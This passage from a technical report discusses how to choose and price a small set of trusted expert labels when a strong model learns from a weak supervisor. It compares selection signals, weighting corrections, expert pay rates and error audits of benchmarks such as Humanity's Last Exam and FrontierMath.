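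But the labels in this experiment were not really trusted, since a grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct. Muennighoff and colleagues accepted this because they wanted the student to learn how to reason. They believe that the model had already acquired this ability in pretraining and that finetuning only activated it. A label that is only a verdict contains no reasoning, so the student can learn nothing useful from a wrong one.

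Small sets may also be less effective on the hardest questions. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) collects published results for the same Qwen model. On AIME as a whole, training on the best 1,000 examples worked slightly better than training on 59,000 or 114,000. On only the hardest AIME questions, the score rose from 1.0% without training to 28.4% with 1,000 examples, 52.1% with 10,000 and 64.9% with a million. These training sets came from different projects, so size may not be the only reason for the improvement. Still, it would be risky to assume that a few hundred labels will be enough for cases the student can hardly ever solve.

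### Few labels or many

The best difficulty may depend on the size of the set. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) studied which examples to keep when cutting down a dataset. It analysed a simple classifier that draws a straight boundary between two classes, where examples far from the true boundary are easy and those close to it are hard. Keeping the hardest examples worked best when the original dataset was large. When it was small, keeping the easiest worked best, and keeping the hardest was worse than choosing at random.

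This happens because easy examples show roughly where the boundary lies, while hard ones settle its exact position. A model that doesn't yet know the rough position can't make good use of hard examples and tends to overfit them. Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch in an image-recognition network. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) has since proved a version of the result. It shows that a slightly modified rule of keeping hard examples is optimal when examples are plentiful relative to the number of input dimensions, and that keeping easy ones is optimal when examples are scarce.

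Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, asked which examples to label in the first place. In their theory, the learner masters an easy region and a hard region separately. Here is one of their examples with the units rescaled. Easy cases make up 80% of the total, and the error on hard cases falls ten times more slowly with each label:

total error = 0.8 × e^(−*n*₁/10) + 0.2 × e^(−*n*₂/100)

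where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of easy and hard cases with labels. The first label on an easy case reduces the total error by about 0.08, and the first on a hard case by only 0.002. But the benefit of easy labels runs out quickly. If the developer has labelled cases at random so far, the next label is worth more on an easy case up to about 47 labels, and on a hard case after that.

Hacohen and colleagues then ran image classification experiments with one to ten labels per class. Their method groups similar images together and labels the most typical image in each group. A ten-class classifier trained on ten labelled images chosen this way, along with many unlabelled ones, reached 93.2% accuracy, which they report as a 39.4% improvement over ten random images. Choosing the images the model was least certain about did no better than choosing at random.

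With only ten labels, the hard images themselves caused the poor results, rather than any failure by the model to identify them. Choosing images by the uncertainty of a second network, trained on the whole labelled dataset, gave even worse results.

Where the switch happens depends on the task, and Hacohen and colleagues left open how to predict it. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) suggests comparing small-budget and large-budget strategies with random selection to find out whether a task's budget counts as small or large.

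These experiments used image classifiers, and a pretrained language model may need far fewer labels to learn the basics of a task. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) ran a related test on language models. Two large models each answered 12,000 mathematics questions. For every question, the researchers trained the student on either the solution it was most likely to have written itself or the one it was least likely to have written.

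After one pass through the data, the familiar solutions worked better on nearly every test for students of all sizes. After five passes, the familiar solutions still worked better for students with up to 4 billion parameters, but the unfamiliar ones worked better on six of ten tests for a student with 7 billion parameters and on nine of ten for one with 8 billion. Smaller students trained on unfamiliar solutions often got stuck repeating themselves.

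A larger student can benefit from harder material if training lasts long enough, but the evidence is not very strong. Many of the differences for the larger students were small, and each score was the best of 20 saved versions of the model. The students also came from different Qwen generations, so size was not the only difference between them. Dang and colleagues varied the solution to each question, not the difficulty of the questions, so they did not test which questions an expert should answer.

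### When weak labels already cover the easy cases

The developer's position differs from all of these because the developer already has thousands of weak labels, and most of those on easy cases are right. In the formula above, this is like starting with a large *n*₁. If weak labels have already reduced the error on easy cases almost to zero, even the first trusted label is worth more on a hard case. The argument for easy examples in small sets therefore applies mainly to developers who have no weak labels.

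Dohmatob and colleagues provide some theoretical support for dividing the work this way. They extended the analysis of simple classifiers to imperfect labels, which come from a labeller whose boundary is tilted away from the true one:

labeller's error rate = angle between the two boundaries / 180°

A labeller who is wrong on 20% of examples has a boundary tilted by 36 degrees from the true one. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data and a fixed share of it to keep, it is best to keep the hardest examples if the labeller is nearly perfect and the easiest if the labeller is poor. Both results require whoever judges the difficulty to be nearly perfect.

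A labeller whose boundary is tilted from the true one makes most of its errors close to the true boundary, where the hard examples are, so keeping only hard examples would also concentrate the errors. This suggests using weak labels on easy cases and trusted labels on hard ones. But the theorem covers one labeller at a time, not a mixture, and it assumes plenty of data, which a few hundred trusted labels hardly provide. In simulations with small datasets, keeping all the examples was best even when the labels were perfect.

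No published experiment seems to have directly compared adding the same number of trusted labels on hard, easy or random cases to the same set of weak labels. In what is probably the closest experiment, Mallen and Belrose chose second-stage examples by the student's uncertainty, which helped at some budgets. In the first section's example, trusted labels on easy cases would correct no supervisor errors. It would be surprising if they helped the student most, but counting corrections doesn't show how much the student would learn from each.

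Training on hard cases alone also has risks. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) warns that selecting examples by a difficulty score changes the distribution of the training data and can lead to a worse model. For example, a student that trains last on 200 hard cases might learn to predict a security hole in every program. Mixing in some easy cases with their weak labels should reduce this risk with little extra effort.

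Difficulty for the student also matters, especially with reinforcement learning. If weak labels have taught the student to repeat a supervisor's systematic error every time, none of its attempts will match the expert's label, and GRPO will have nothing to reinforce. Supervised finetuning on the same label can still change the student's answer. A developer using GRPO should therefore look for cases where the supervisor is unreliable but the student is right at least occasionally, or run GRPO before the student has fully learned the supervisor's errors.

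A developer could run the missing comparison between hard, easy and random cases by training three copies of the same student, each with 200 trusted labels on one kind of case, and testing them on other hard cases. This would take 600 trusted labels, plus any used for testing. If the advantage of hard cases over random ones were as small as on GSM8K, a test with 200 cases would probably miss it. With few trusted labels, it seems better to skip the comparison and use most of the labels on a varied set of cases that are hard for the supervisor.

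## Picking the individual cases to send to an expert

Trusted labels help most where the weak label is wrong, but the developer can't check directly which labels are wrong without the expert's answers. The developer therefore has to choose cases using signals available beforehand. The four obvious signals are the student's uncertainty, the supervisor's uncertainty, disagreement between the two, and near-identical cases with opposite labels.

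Here is how they would work on five hypothetical programs that a weak supervisor has labelled safe. The percentages are the probability that each model gives to "safe":

| Program | Supervisor | Student | Signal that picks it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 85% | Supervisor's uncertainty |
| B | 85% | 50% | Student's uncertainty |
| C | 90% | 15% | Disagreement |
| D | 85% | 85% | Opposite labels, if a nearly identical program has the label "unsafe" |
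| E | 97% | 97% | None |

If program E has a security hole, all four signals will miss it, because both models are confident, they agree, and similar programs with the same hole probably have the same wrong label. The student most needs an expert for errors like this, since it doesn't tend to correct them by itself.

### The student's uncertainty

Uncertainty sampling usually scores each case by the entropy of the student's prediction. If the student gives "safe" a probability of *p*, then

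entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The entropy is 1 bit when *p* is 50%, 0.47 bits when it is 90% and 0.08 bits when it is 99%. The developer sends the cases with the highest entropy to the expert.

In their two-stage training, Mallen and Belrose first trained the student on weak labels, then bought trusted labels for the examples with the highest entropy instead of for random ones. With a budget of $257, accuracy was 79%, compared with 77% for random examples. The standard deviation over three runs was one point for the first figure and two for the second, so the gain could be noise. Both versions reached 82% with $1,025 and 87% with $4,097.

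A benefit was impossible at most of these budgets. At $65 or less, the best plan included no trusted labels to choose. The best plan for $4,097 had no weak stage, so the student had no basis for judging which cases it was uncertain about. The remaining budgets produced one small gain and one tie.

In the tie at $1,025, uncertainty sampling did best with 90% weak labels and random choice with 30%, so uncertainty sampling used little more than half as many expert labels. Better selection may not explain this difference, because the version with the confidence reward did equally well with the same 90% share while choosing its trusted examples at random.

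Uncertainty sampling also slows the work, because the experts can't start labeling until the first stage of training has finished, and the second stage has to wait for their labels. Mallen and Belrose call this an important practical limitation, and add that searching a large pool for uncertain examples may take extra resources.

The signal is good at finding cases that the student is still unsure about, such as program B, but bad at finding systematic errors that the student has already copied, because the student repeats those with confidence. Measuring uncertainty before the weak stage might avoid this. That would not have worked for Mallen and Belrose, because their student started with a random output layer, but a student that can answer from a prompt has usable probabilities from the start.

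### The supervisor's uncertainty

The supervisor's own probabilities are available as soon as it has labelled the pool, so experts can label cases while the student trains. If those probabilities are accurate, labels that the supervisor is 55% sure of will be wrong 45% of the time. With human supervisors, the developer could ask for a confidence rating or have several people label the same case.

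Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023), in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, studied how a weak model can guide the choice of cases. In their scheme, the weak model only sets each case's chance of selection:

chance of selection = *c* × [*p*(1 − *p*)]^α, up to a maximum of 1

Here *p* is the weak model's probability for one of two answers, and the developer sets *c* so that the expected number of selected cases matches the budget. The exponent α controls how strongly the scheme favours uncertain cases. With α at 0, the choice is random. With α at 0.5, a case with *p* at 50% is about 2.3 times as likely to be selected as a case with *p* at 95%, and with α at 2 it is about 28 times as likely. As α grows, the scheme approaches uncertainty sampling, which takes only the most uncertain cases.

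The researchers tested this on 34,345 street photographs, where the task was to say whether each contained a car. They trained one selecting model on 1,472 labelled photographs and another on 14,720. When the scheme favoured photographs the selecting model was uncertain about, a classifier trained on about 40% of the pool did at least as well as one trained on all of it. Using the better selecting model helped little or not at all, and the weaker one gave better results when the researchers cut the pool to a tenth of its size. A model that is too weak to label the cases can evidently still choose them well enough.

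How strongly to favour uncertain cases depended on what share of the pool the budget covered. When it covered less than 30%, a mild preference for uncertain photographs (α = 0.5) did much better than a strong one (α = 2) or taking only the most uncertain. A developer who picks 200 cases out of 10,000 is selecting 2%, so a mild preference is probably safer than a strict ranking by uncertainty.

These results only partly carry over to weak supervisors. The classifier was simple and used fixed image features, and the model that selected the cases was weak because it had seen few labels. Those labels were all correct, so its uncertainty was probably a fair guide to where it was wrong. A weak supervisor can also be wrong without being uncertain. For example, a reviewer who has never heard of some kind of security hole won't be uncertain about the programs that contain it.

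### Disagreement between student and supervisor

A simple score for disagreement is the probability that the student gives to the answer the supervisor rejected, which is 85% for program C. This score finds some errors that the supervisor is confident about, which the supervisor's own uncertainty can't do. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) treats weak-to-strong generalization as the result of complementary knowledge, where a 60% accurate student can learn from a 70% accurate supervisor and reach 75%. Such differences in knowledge show up as disagreements.

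The developer should measure how often the student disagrees with the weak labels before training it much on them, because that training teaches it to agree. Even when the student disagrees with a wrong label, it might have answered correctly without the expert's label. In that case the expert's label helps the student keep a correct answer, which is useful, but less so than correcting an error it would have kept.

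Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used disagreement to decide which pairs of replies people should compare. GPT-4o first labelled every pair in two datasets, one of chat replies and one of summaries. A reward model with 8 billion parameters trained on those labels, and the researchers then computed, for each pair,

margin = reward for the reply that the label prefers − reward for the other reply

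A large positive margin means the reward model's scores match the label, while a negative one means the label conflicts with what the model has learned from the rest of the data. The method reverses the labels with the most negative margins without human review, and sends the pairs with the next-lowest margins to people for labelling. A new reward model then trains on the human-labelled pairs, each repeated four times, and on the AI-labelled pairs with high margins. The cycle repeats with a new batch of human labels.

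After several rounds, people had supplied labels for 6% of the chat pairs and 7% of the summaries. The final reward model labelled the whole dataset, and a language model trained on the result. The table shows how often a judge model preferred its outputs to those of the same model before preference training, in percent:

| Source of the labels | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
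| GPT-4o, with people labelling the same number of random pairs | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| RLTHF | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| People only | 55.7 | 60.2 |

Hand-labelling only 6% of the pairs impressively did better than hand-labelling all of them. However, the chat dataset has 161,000 pairs, so 6% is still nearly 10,000 labels. GPT-4o was also stronger than the models it supervised, so this is a test of cheap labels, not of a weak supervisor.

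Better selection alone does not explain the method's advantage over random pairs. When Xu and colleagues ran their method without repeating the human-labelled pairs or filtering the AI labels, the reward model's accuracy on chat rose from 75.0% to only 75.8% after five rounds, compared with 87.7% for the full method. Choosing the right pairs for people to label had almost no effect unless training also gave those labels more influence. The random arm, as the paper describes it, simply mixed the human labels in with the rest.

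Xu and colleagues took their human labels from existing datasets, which contain many mistakes, so they trained a reward model on all the human labels and reversed those that conflicted with its predictions. This changed 25% of the chat labels and 20% of the summary labels, and they treated the resulting labels as correct. Labels changed this way are probably easier for another reward model to predict, which would make a method built on reward models look better than it is.

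### Near-identical cases with opposite labels

If two cases are almost the same but have opposite weak labels, either one label is wrong or the correct answer depends on a small detail. An expert is useful in either situation. To find such pairs, a developer can score each case by its distance to the nearest case with the opposite label, measured in a model's internal representation, and send the closest pairs to the expert.

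*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google uses such pairs to train models that detect unsafe ads. A language model first labels a large collection of ads from a written description of, say, clickbait. An algorithm then clusters similar ads, separately for those labelled "clickbait" and those labelled "benign". Where a clickbait cluster overlaps with a benign one, the process finds the closest pairs with different labels and sends them to experts. If there are too many pairs for the experts to label, it prioritizes pairs that cover more of the range of ads.

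The method then splits the expert labels at random, using one part to fine-tune the model and the other to measure how well the model agrees with the experts. The fine-tuned model relabels the ads, and the process repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or until it stops improving.

Krause and Chang measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

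kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two people each call 95% of ads benign. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of them. If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is (95 − 90.5)/(100 − 90.5), or about 0.47.

They tested the process on an easier and a harder task with two small Gemini models. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. The process used about 400 expert labels for fine-tuning on the easier task and about 250 on the harder one, plus another 250 and 150 for evaluation. These are the kappas between each model and the experts:

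| Model and task | About 100,000 crowd labels | 250 to 400 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

Only the larger model clearly improved, but the smaller one matched its results from 100,000 labels with a few hundred, which is still a large reduction in labeling. Even the best result was well below the agreement among the experts, which was 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one. The 10,000 in the title refers to larger models in production, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results.

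Using close pairs with opposite labels as a signal has a weakness that follows from the theory by Lang and colleagues. Such pairs tend to reveal errors with many correctly labelled neighbours, which a student can often correct without help. If every program with a certain security hole is labelled "safe", the hole produces no such pairs. The signal is better for locating a boundary precisely than for finding a whole region that the supervisor gets wrong.

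### Better labels or better selection

Clever selection may not fully explain Google's result, because the two sets of training data differed in at least three ways. The expert labels were more accurate, since the crowd workers' kappa with the experts was only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. The selected ads were also closer to the boundary, and about 40% of them were violations, compared with about 5% of the crowd-labelled ads. At 5%, a random sample of 400 ads would contain about 20 violations, while the selected set had about 160.

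An experiment that separated these effects would need a third model, trained on expert labels for the same number of random ads:

effect of better labels and a smaller set = (expert labels, random ads) − (crowd labels, random ads)

effect of selection = (expert labels, selected ads) − (expert labels, random ads)

Training a fourth model on random ads with the same share of violations as the selected set would show how much of the selection effect came from balance alone. Krause and Chang report neither comparison. In their experience, expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts' kappa is above 0.8, which suggests that a good part of the gain comes from label quality.

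The test may also have favoured the selected set. Krause and Chang evaluated the crowd-trained models on ads they had chosen with their own process, which had the same mix of close calls and violations as the expert training data. The results might have been different on ordinary traffic, where they say less than 1% of ads are clickbait.

Mallen and Belrose did hold label quality fixed, using equally accurate trusted labels in both versions. Selection added two points at one budget and nothing at the next. Their selection signal and type of task differed from Google's, so this doesn't show that Google's selection was useless. But until somebody runs the comparison, a developer should expect most of the benefit of a small expert set to come from the labels being right.

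### Cases that no model learns from

A case can also be uncertain because it has no clear answer or because the student can't learn to answer it. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight selection methods, including uncertainty sampling and methods that select for variety, on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. Across five models and four datasets, the methods did little or no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse.

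To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on an entire dataset and tracked its confidence in the correct answer to each question during training. For 25% to 30% of the questions, confidence stayed low throughout. Some of these questions required the model to read text in the picture or to know facts that the picture didn't show. Others were ambiguous, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things. The selection methods selected many of these questions early on and moved to easier ones only as the hard ones ran out.

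When the researchers removed half of the pool, mostly questions of this kind, the selection methods needed only a third to a half as many labels as random choice. This explains the failure but doesn't fix it, because the researchers had to know all the correct answers to decide which questions to remove.

Today's models can read text in pictures, so some of those questions would no longer be a problem, but ambiguous ones still would be. The danger is also greater with a small budget, since the methods Karamcheti and colleagues used eventually exhausted the unlearnable questions, while 200 labels might all go to such cases. A simple precaution is to let the expert skip any case that has no clear answer, and to limit how many cases come from any one group of similar ones. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest training a second model between rounds to recognise unlearnable cases.

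Selecting cases by disagreement should suffer less from this problem than selecting them by uncertainty, because the student will disagree strongly with the supervisor only when it is fairly sure of a different answer.

### Correcting estimates made from selected cases

The developer can also use the expert's answers to estimate how often the supervisor is wrong, but the estimate will be misleading unless the developer corrects for how the cases were chosen. In the first section's example, the supervisor makes 800 errors on 10,000 cases, all of them among the 2,000 hard ones, so its error rate is 8%. Suppose the developer gives each hard case an 8% chance of going to the expert and each easy case a 0.5% chance. On average, the expert then sees 160 hard cases and 40 easy ones, and finds 64 errors. The error rate among those 200 cases is 32%, which is four times the true rate.

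The correction is to weight each case by one over its chance of selection:

estimated error rate = (sum of 1/chance over the errors found) / (number of cases in the pool)

Each hard case now counts as 1/0.08, or 12.5 cases, because it stands for the others that might have been chosen in its place. The 64 errors count as 800, which gives the correct rate of 8%. However, cases that were unlikely to be chosen have a large influence on the estimate. Each easy case counts as 200, so a single unexpected error among them would raise the estimate by two percentage points.

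Weighting works only if every case has some chance of being selected. If a developer takes the 200 most uncertain cases, as Mallen and Belrose did, the rest have no chance, and weighting can't correct for their absence.

Developers can apply the same weights to the training loss, so that on average the selected cases produce the same loss as the whole pool would. Many earlier methods did this, but Kolossov and colleagues found it unnecessary and sometimes harmful. For example, when a developer estimates the slope of a straight line from noisy points spread evenly between −1 and 1, the points at the two ends are the most informative. For a budget of a tenth of the points, Kolossov and colleagues' formulas imply that using the outermost ones without weights gives about half the squared error of the best weighted scheme, because weighting reduces the influence of the most informative points.

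Their argument holds only if the selection doesn't change which model fits best. In the example, the slope is the same everywhere, so a line fitted to the ends also fits the middle. If the true relationship were curved, a line fitted to the outermost points would fit badly in between. A student trained only on hard cases could go wrong in a similar way. It therefore makes sense to use the weights for every estimate, but in training only if a trial shows that they help.

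### Keeping a random share

Since all four signals miss errors like program E, some of the expert's time should go to cases chosen at random. A quarter of it seems reasonable, though this is a judgment, not an experimental result.

If the signals identified the hard cases perfectly, 200 labels on those cases would correct about 80 errors. If the developer moved 50 of those labels to random cases, the remaining 150 would correct about 60 errors and the 50 random ones about four, which is roughly 16 fewer corrections in total. Real signals are less accurate, so the difference would probably be smaller.

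In return, the developer has a chance of finding errors that are otherwise invisible. If a group of errors makes up a share *s* of the pool, the chance that *n* random labels include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

Suppose 200 of the supervisor's 800 errors come from one kind of security hole that the student also confidently overlooks. These 200 programs make up 2% of the pool, so a random sample of 50 programs for the expert to label has a 64% chance of including at least one. One is often enough to act on, because the developer can then search for similar programs and send a few to the expert too.

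The chance improves if the developer draws the random cases only from those on which student and supervisor are confident and agree, since the four signals already cover the rest. If there are 7,000 such cases and they include all 200 errors, the chance rises to about 77%. Xu and colleagues include a check of this kind, in which people look at pairs where the reward model strongly agrees with the AI labels. But the check covers less than 0.1% of the data and is meant to detect a serious misunderstanding of the task, so it could easily miss a smaller group of shared errors.

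Even if all 50 labels confirm the supervisor's answers, the result is only mildly reassuring. The developer can then be 95% confident that the supervisor got fewer than about 6% of those 7,000 cases wrong, but that could still mean about 400 errors.

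## What expert labels cost and how often they are wrong

The examples so far have mostly treated the expert as always right, and Mallen and Belrose assumed a trusted label costs $1. A real expert label on difficult material can easily cost $50, and experts get a sizeable share of such questions wrong. The developer therefore has to choose between buying more labels and checking the ones already bought.

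### From hourly pay to the price of a label

Many of the published prices come from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI models. In January 2026 it advertised rates from $10 an hour for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts, and claimed an average of $86, according to Fortune (2026). A later Swedish article, Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, puts Mercor's average at $111, with $110 to $250 for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. The average AI trainer across the industry earns $31. More recently, recruiters have offered $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys and $170 to condensed matter physicists, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

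These are advertised rates for the workers, and the developer pays more. Dagens PS reports that Mercor pays out over $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, and that its gross revenue has passed $2 billion a year. This suggests its clients pay very roughly a third more than the experts receive.

The price of a label also depends on how long the expert needs. At $111 an hour, a half-hour label costs about $55, so 200 of them cost $11,100 before the recruiter's share. A typical problem in FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, takes a researcher in the right field several hours. At $170 an hour, a three-hour answer costs $510.

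Paying one expert for a label buys an unchecked answer. To check it fully, a second expert must solve the problem independently, which at least doubles the price. This makes it tempting to pay for the question and skimp on the check. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), by Phan, Gatti and colleagues, describes a $500,000 prize pool for writing very hard questions, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 and $500 for each of the next 500. Each question had one to three reviews in the first round. But according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes per question and did not have to check the answer fully.

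The developer should also check that the label comes from the expert. Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI. A spokeswoman told Mint that some contractors had done this (*Job seekers find a new source of income*). A label written with AI costs as much as an expert's own but may repeat the errors of a model much like the student.

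### How often experts disagree on GPQA

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later recognised. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, although they could use the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

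An answer counts as an error here if it differs from the question writer's, so the 65% measures agreement between two experts, and the writer may be the one who is wrong in some of the disagreements. If the writer is always right, the second expert is right 65% of the time. If both are equally reliable and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, each is right about 80% of the time.

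The people from other fields resemble weak supervisors, and more time did not make up for the knowledge they lacked. GPQA Diamond, the best-known part of the set, keeps the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. Trusted labels seem most worthwhile for questions like these. But the filter also removes every question that an expert checker got wrong, so the answers in GPQA Diamond are probably more reliable than a developer's own expert labels would be. The filter is also expensive, because it keeps only 44% of the questions. Some of the others were removed because the non-experts could answer them, not because the experts couldn't.

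### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from many academic fields. FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents, audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions that contain no images, using independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers, which the audit counted as wrong. The literature supported about 50%, and the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Scale AI, which helped organise the exam, later checked the answers itself and put the error rate at 18%. The true rate is uncertain, but even 18% is high for answers that developers use to grade their best models.

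Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba then checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified* (2026). They accepted a question unchanged only if its wording led to a unique or properly qualified answer, the listed answer was correct, including its units and format, and they saw no serious ambiguity. Of the 2,500 questions, 668 passed. They repaired another 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The share of wrong answers may be lower than the 73% of questions that didn't pass, since some of the repaired questions may have had a correct answer but an unclear statement.

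Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average after the revision, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. Many of the models' apparent mistakes were therefore due to errors in the exam. The checkers used models' answers as evidence, which may have biased some corrections towards the answers models tend to give, but human experts made the final decisions.

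FrontierMath needed about as much correction, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted its problems. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of them. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, out of what must originally have been 350. The 42% counts every problem that Epoch corrected or removed, and the changelog does not separate wrong answers from faulty questions. A month earlier, in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch had reported that an AI-assisted review flagged "fatal errors" in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of these flags were valid.

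Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 research-level problems (38%) and 128 of the other 300 (43%), so errors were not more common in the hardest problems. Among problems that are all very hard, difficulty seems to be a poor guide to which expert answers need checking.

### Why errors collect in questions that models fail

Ríos attributes the errors in Humanity's Last Exam partly to how the organisers selected questions. They accepted a question only if leading models failed to give the listed answer. A model can fail because the question is hard or because the listed answer is wrong.

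Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and get 95% of the answers right, while a model gets 90% right. The model fails 95 of the 950 questions whose listed answer is correct. On the 50 whose listed answer is wrong, it gives the true answer about 45 times and so appears to fail. The organisers would keep these 140 questions, and nearly a third of them would have a wrong listed answer, compared with 5% of the original set.

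A developer who kept only the expert labels that contradict the student would run into the same problem. Choosing cases where the student and supervisor disagree is safer, because the developer chooses them before the expert answers. Even then, the expert labels that contradict a capable student are the most likely to be wrong, though they are also the ones that could teach the student most.

### How many weak labels an expert label replaces

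Whether an imperfect expert is worth the money depends on whether the cheap labels are wrong at random. Suppose the student is learning a yes-or-no rule from many cases, with labels written as +1 and −1. If a share *r* of the labels is wrong at random, the wrong labels cancel some of the right ones, and the average signal shrinks to 1 − 2*r* of its full strength. The chance variation in a single label stays about the same, and averaging reduces it only with the square root of the number of labels. Making up for the weaker signal therefore takes a larger number of labels:

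noisy labels needed to replace one correct label ≈ 1 / (1 − 2*r*)²

| Accuracy of the labels | Number worth one correct label |
|---|---|
| 55% | 100 |
| 60% | 25 |
| 70% | 6.3 |
| 85% | 2.0 |
| 95% | 1.2 |

For labels that are 80% accurate, the formula gives 2.8, close to the 2.6 from the text-classification experiment described earlier. The formula works best when each case reveals only a little about the rule. When a few correct labels could be enough to identify the rule, each one is worth more than the table shows.

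If weak labels are 60% accurate and cost $0.10 each, it takes 25 of them, or $2.50, to match the value of one correct label. With expert labels that are 85% accurate and cost $1 each, the same value costs about $2.04. The expert labels are slightly better value because each is worth about 12 weak labels but costs only 10 times as much. If they cost more than about 12 times as much, the developer should buy weak labels instead.

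Real price ratios are often higher. If an ordinary annotator earning $31 an hour takes five minutes, the label costs about $2.60. A label that takes an expert half an hour at $111 an hour costs 21 times as much. If errors were random, the developer would do better to hire the ordinary annotator. If the expert is right only 65% of the time on yes-or-no questions, 11 expert labels would be needed to match one correct label, and weak labels would be cheaper even at the notional prices.

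This calculation fails for systematic errors. Suppose the supervisor is again right on 60% of the hard programs, but this time it is wrong on every program with a certain security hole and right on all the others. Twenty-five weak labels on programs with the hole would all repeat the same mistake, and buying 1,000 more would only make the student more likely to learn it. On these programs *r* is 1, but squaring removes the minus sign, so the formula gives each wrong label the same value as a correct one. That would make sense only if the developer already knew to reverse the labels.

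Labels from an expert who is right on 85% of the programs with the hole move the student toward the right answer, and more of these labels move it further. So the main reason to pay for an expert is that the expert's errors differ from the supervisor's. Experts can make systematic errors too. If everyone trained in a field has learned the same false claim, ten of them will agree on the wrong answer.

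### When a second opinion pays

To get a second opinion, a developer could have two experts label each case independently and a third decide where they differ. If each expert is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the first two disagree on about 26% of cases. The developer then pays for 2.26 labels per case on average, and the final label is right 94% of the time. At $55 a label, 200 cases checked this way cost about $25,000, compared with $11,100 for 200 cases labelled by one expert.

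For training, a developer with plenty of hard cases usually gets better value from labelling new cases once than from checking labels. A single expert label costs $1 and, by the formula above, is worth 0.49 of a correct one. A checked label is worth 0.77 but costs $2.26, which comes to 0.34 per dollar.

When hard cases are scarce or expensive to find, checking existing labels can be a better use of money than labeling new cases. At $1 per label, checking is better once finding and preparing each new case costs more than about $1.20. A developer with only 200 examples of a rare failure can't buy more, so a second opinion on those labels may be the only way to improve the set.

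A developer can also check only some of the labels. In the first section's example, the expert labels 200 hard cases and the supervisor is wrong on 80 of them. An expert who is right 85% of the time, independently of the supervisor, corrects 68 of those errors but replaces 18 correct weak labels with wrong ones, for a net gain of 50 correct labels.

The 86 cases where the expert and the supervisor differ contain every change the expert made, good or bad. Sending only these to a second expert, and to a third where the first two differ, takes about 112 extra labels and raises the net gain to about 61. Checking all 200 cases in the same way takes about 251 extra labels and raises the net gain to 68. Checking only the 86 therefore brings nearly two thirds of the improvement for less than half the money, but it misses the 12 cases where the first expert and the supervisor made the same mistake.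 In practice there would probably be more than 12, because a case that misleads one person is more likely to mislead another.

Test labels need more checking than training labels. If test labels are 85% accurate, a perfect student scores 85%. A student that is right 90% of the time scores 78%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 71%, so a ten-point difference in accuracy is measured as seven. A larger test set makes these scores more precise but doesn't correct them. Systematic errors are worse, because a student that has learned the experts' mistakes will score higher than one that answers correctly.

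A strong model can also provide a cheap second opinion on labels. At Epoch, an AI-assisted review flagged math problems that expert mathematicians had already vetted, and people then reviewed the flagged problems. The developer should let the model flag labels but not change them, and should prefer a model other than the student. If the student did the flagging, its mistakes would affect which labels it learns from.

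### Written reasons and adjudication

Counting votes treats every opinion equally, even if one expert has found a decisive flaw that the others missed. In adjudication, another expert reads the competing answers and the reasons for them, then decides. When Zhai and colleagues repaired Humanity's Last Exam, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections to each flawed question. Internal experts then chose one version or combined the two, with as few changes as possible.

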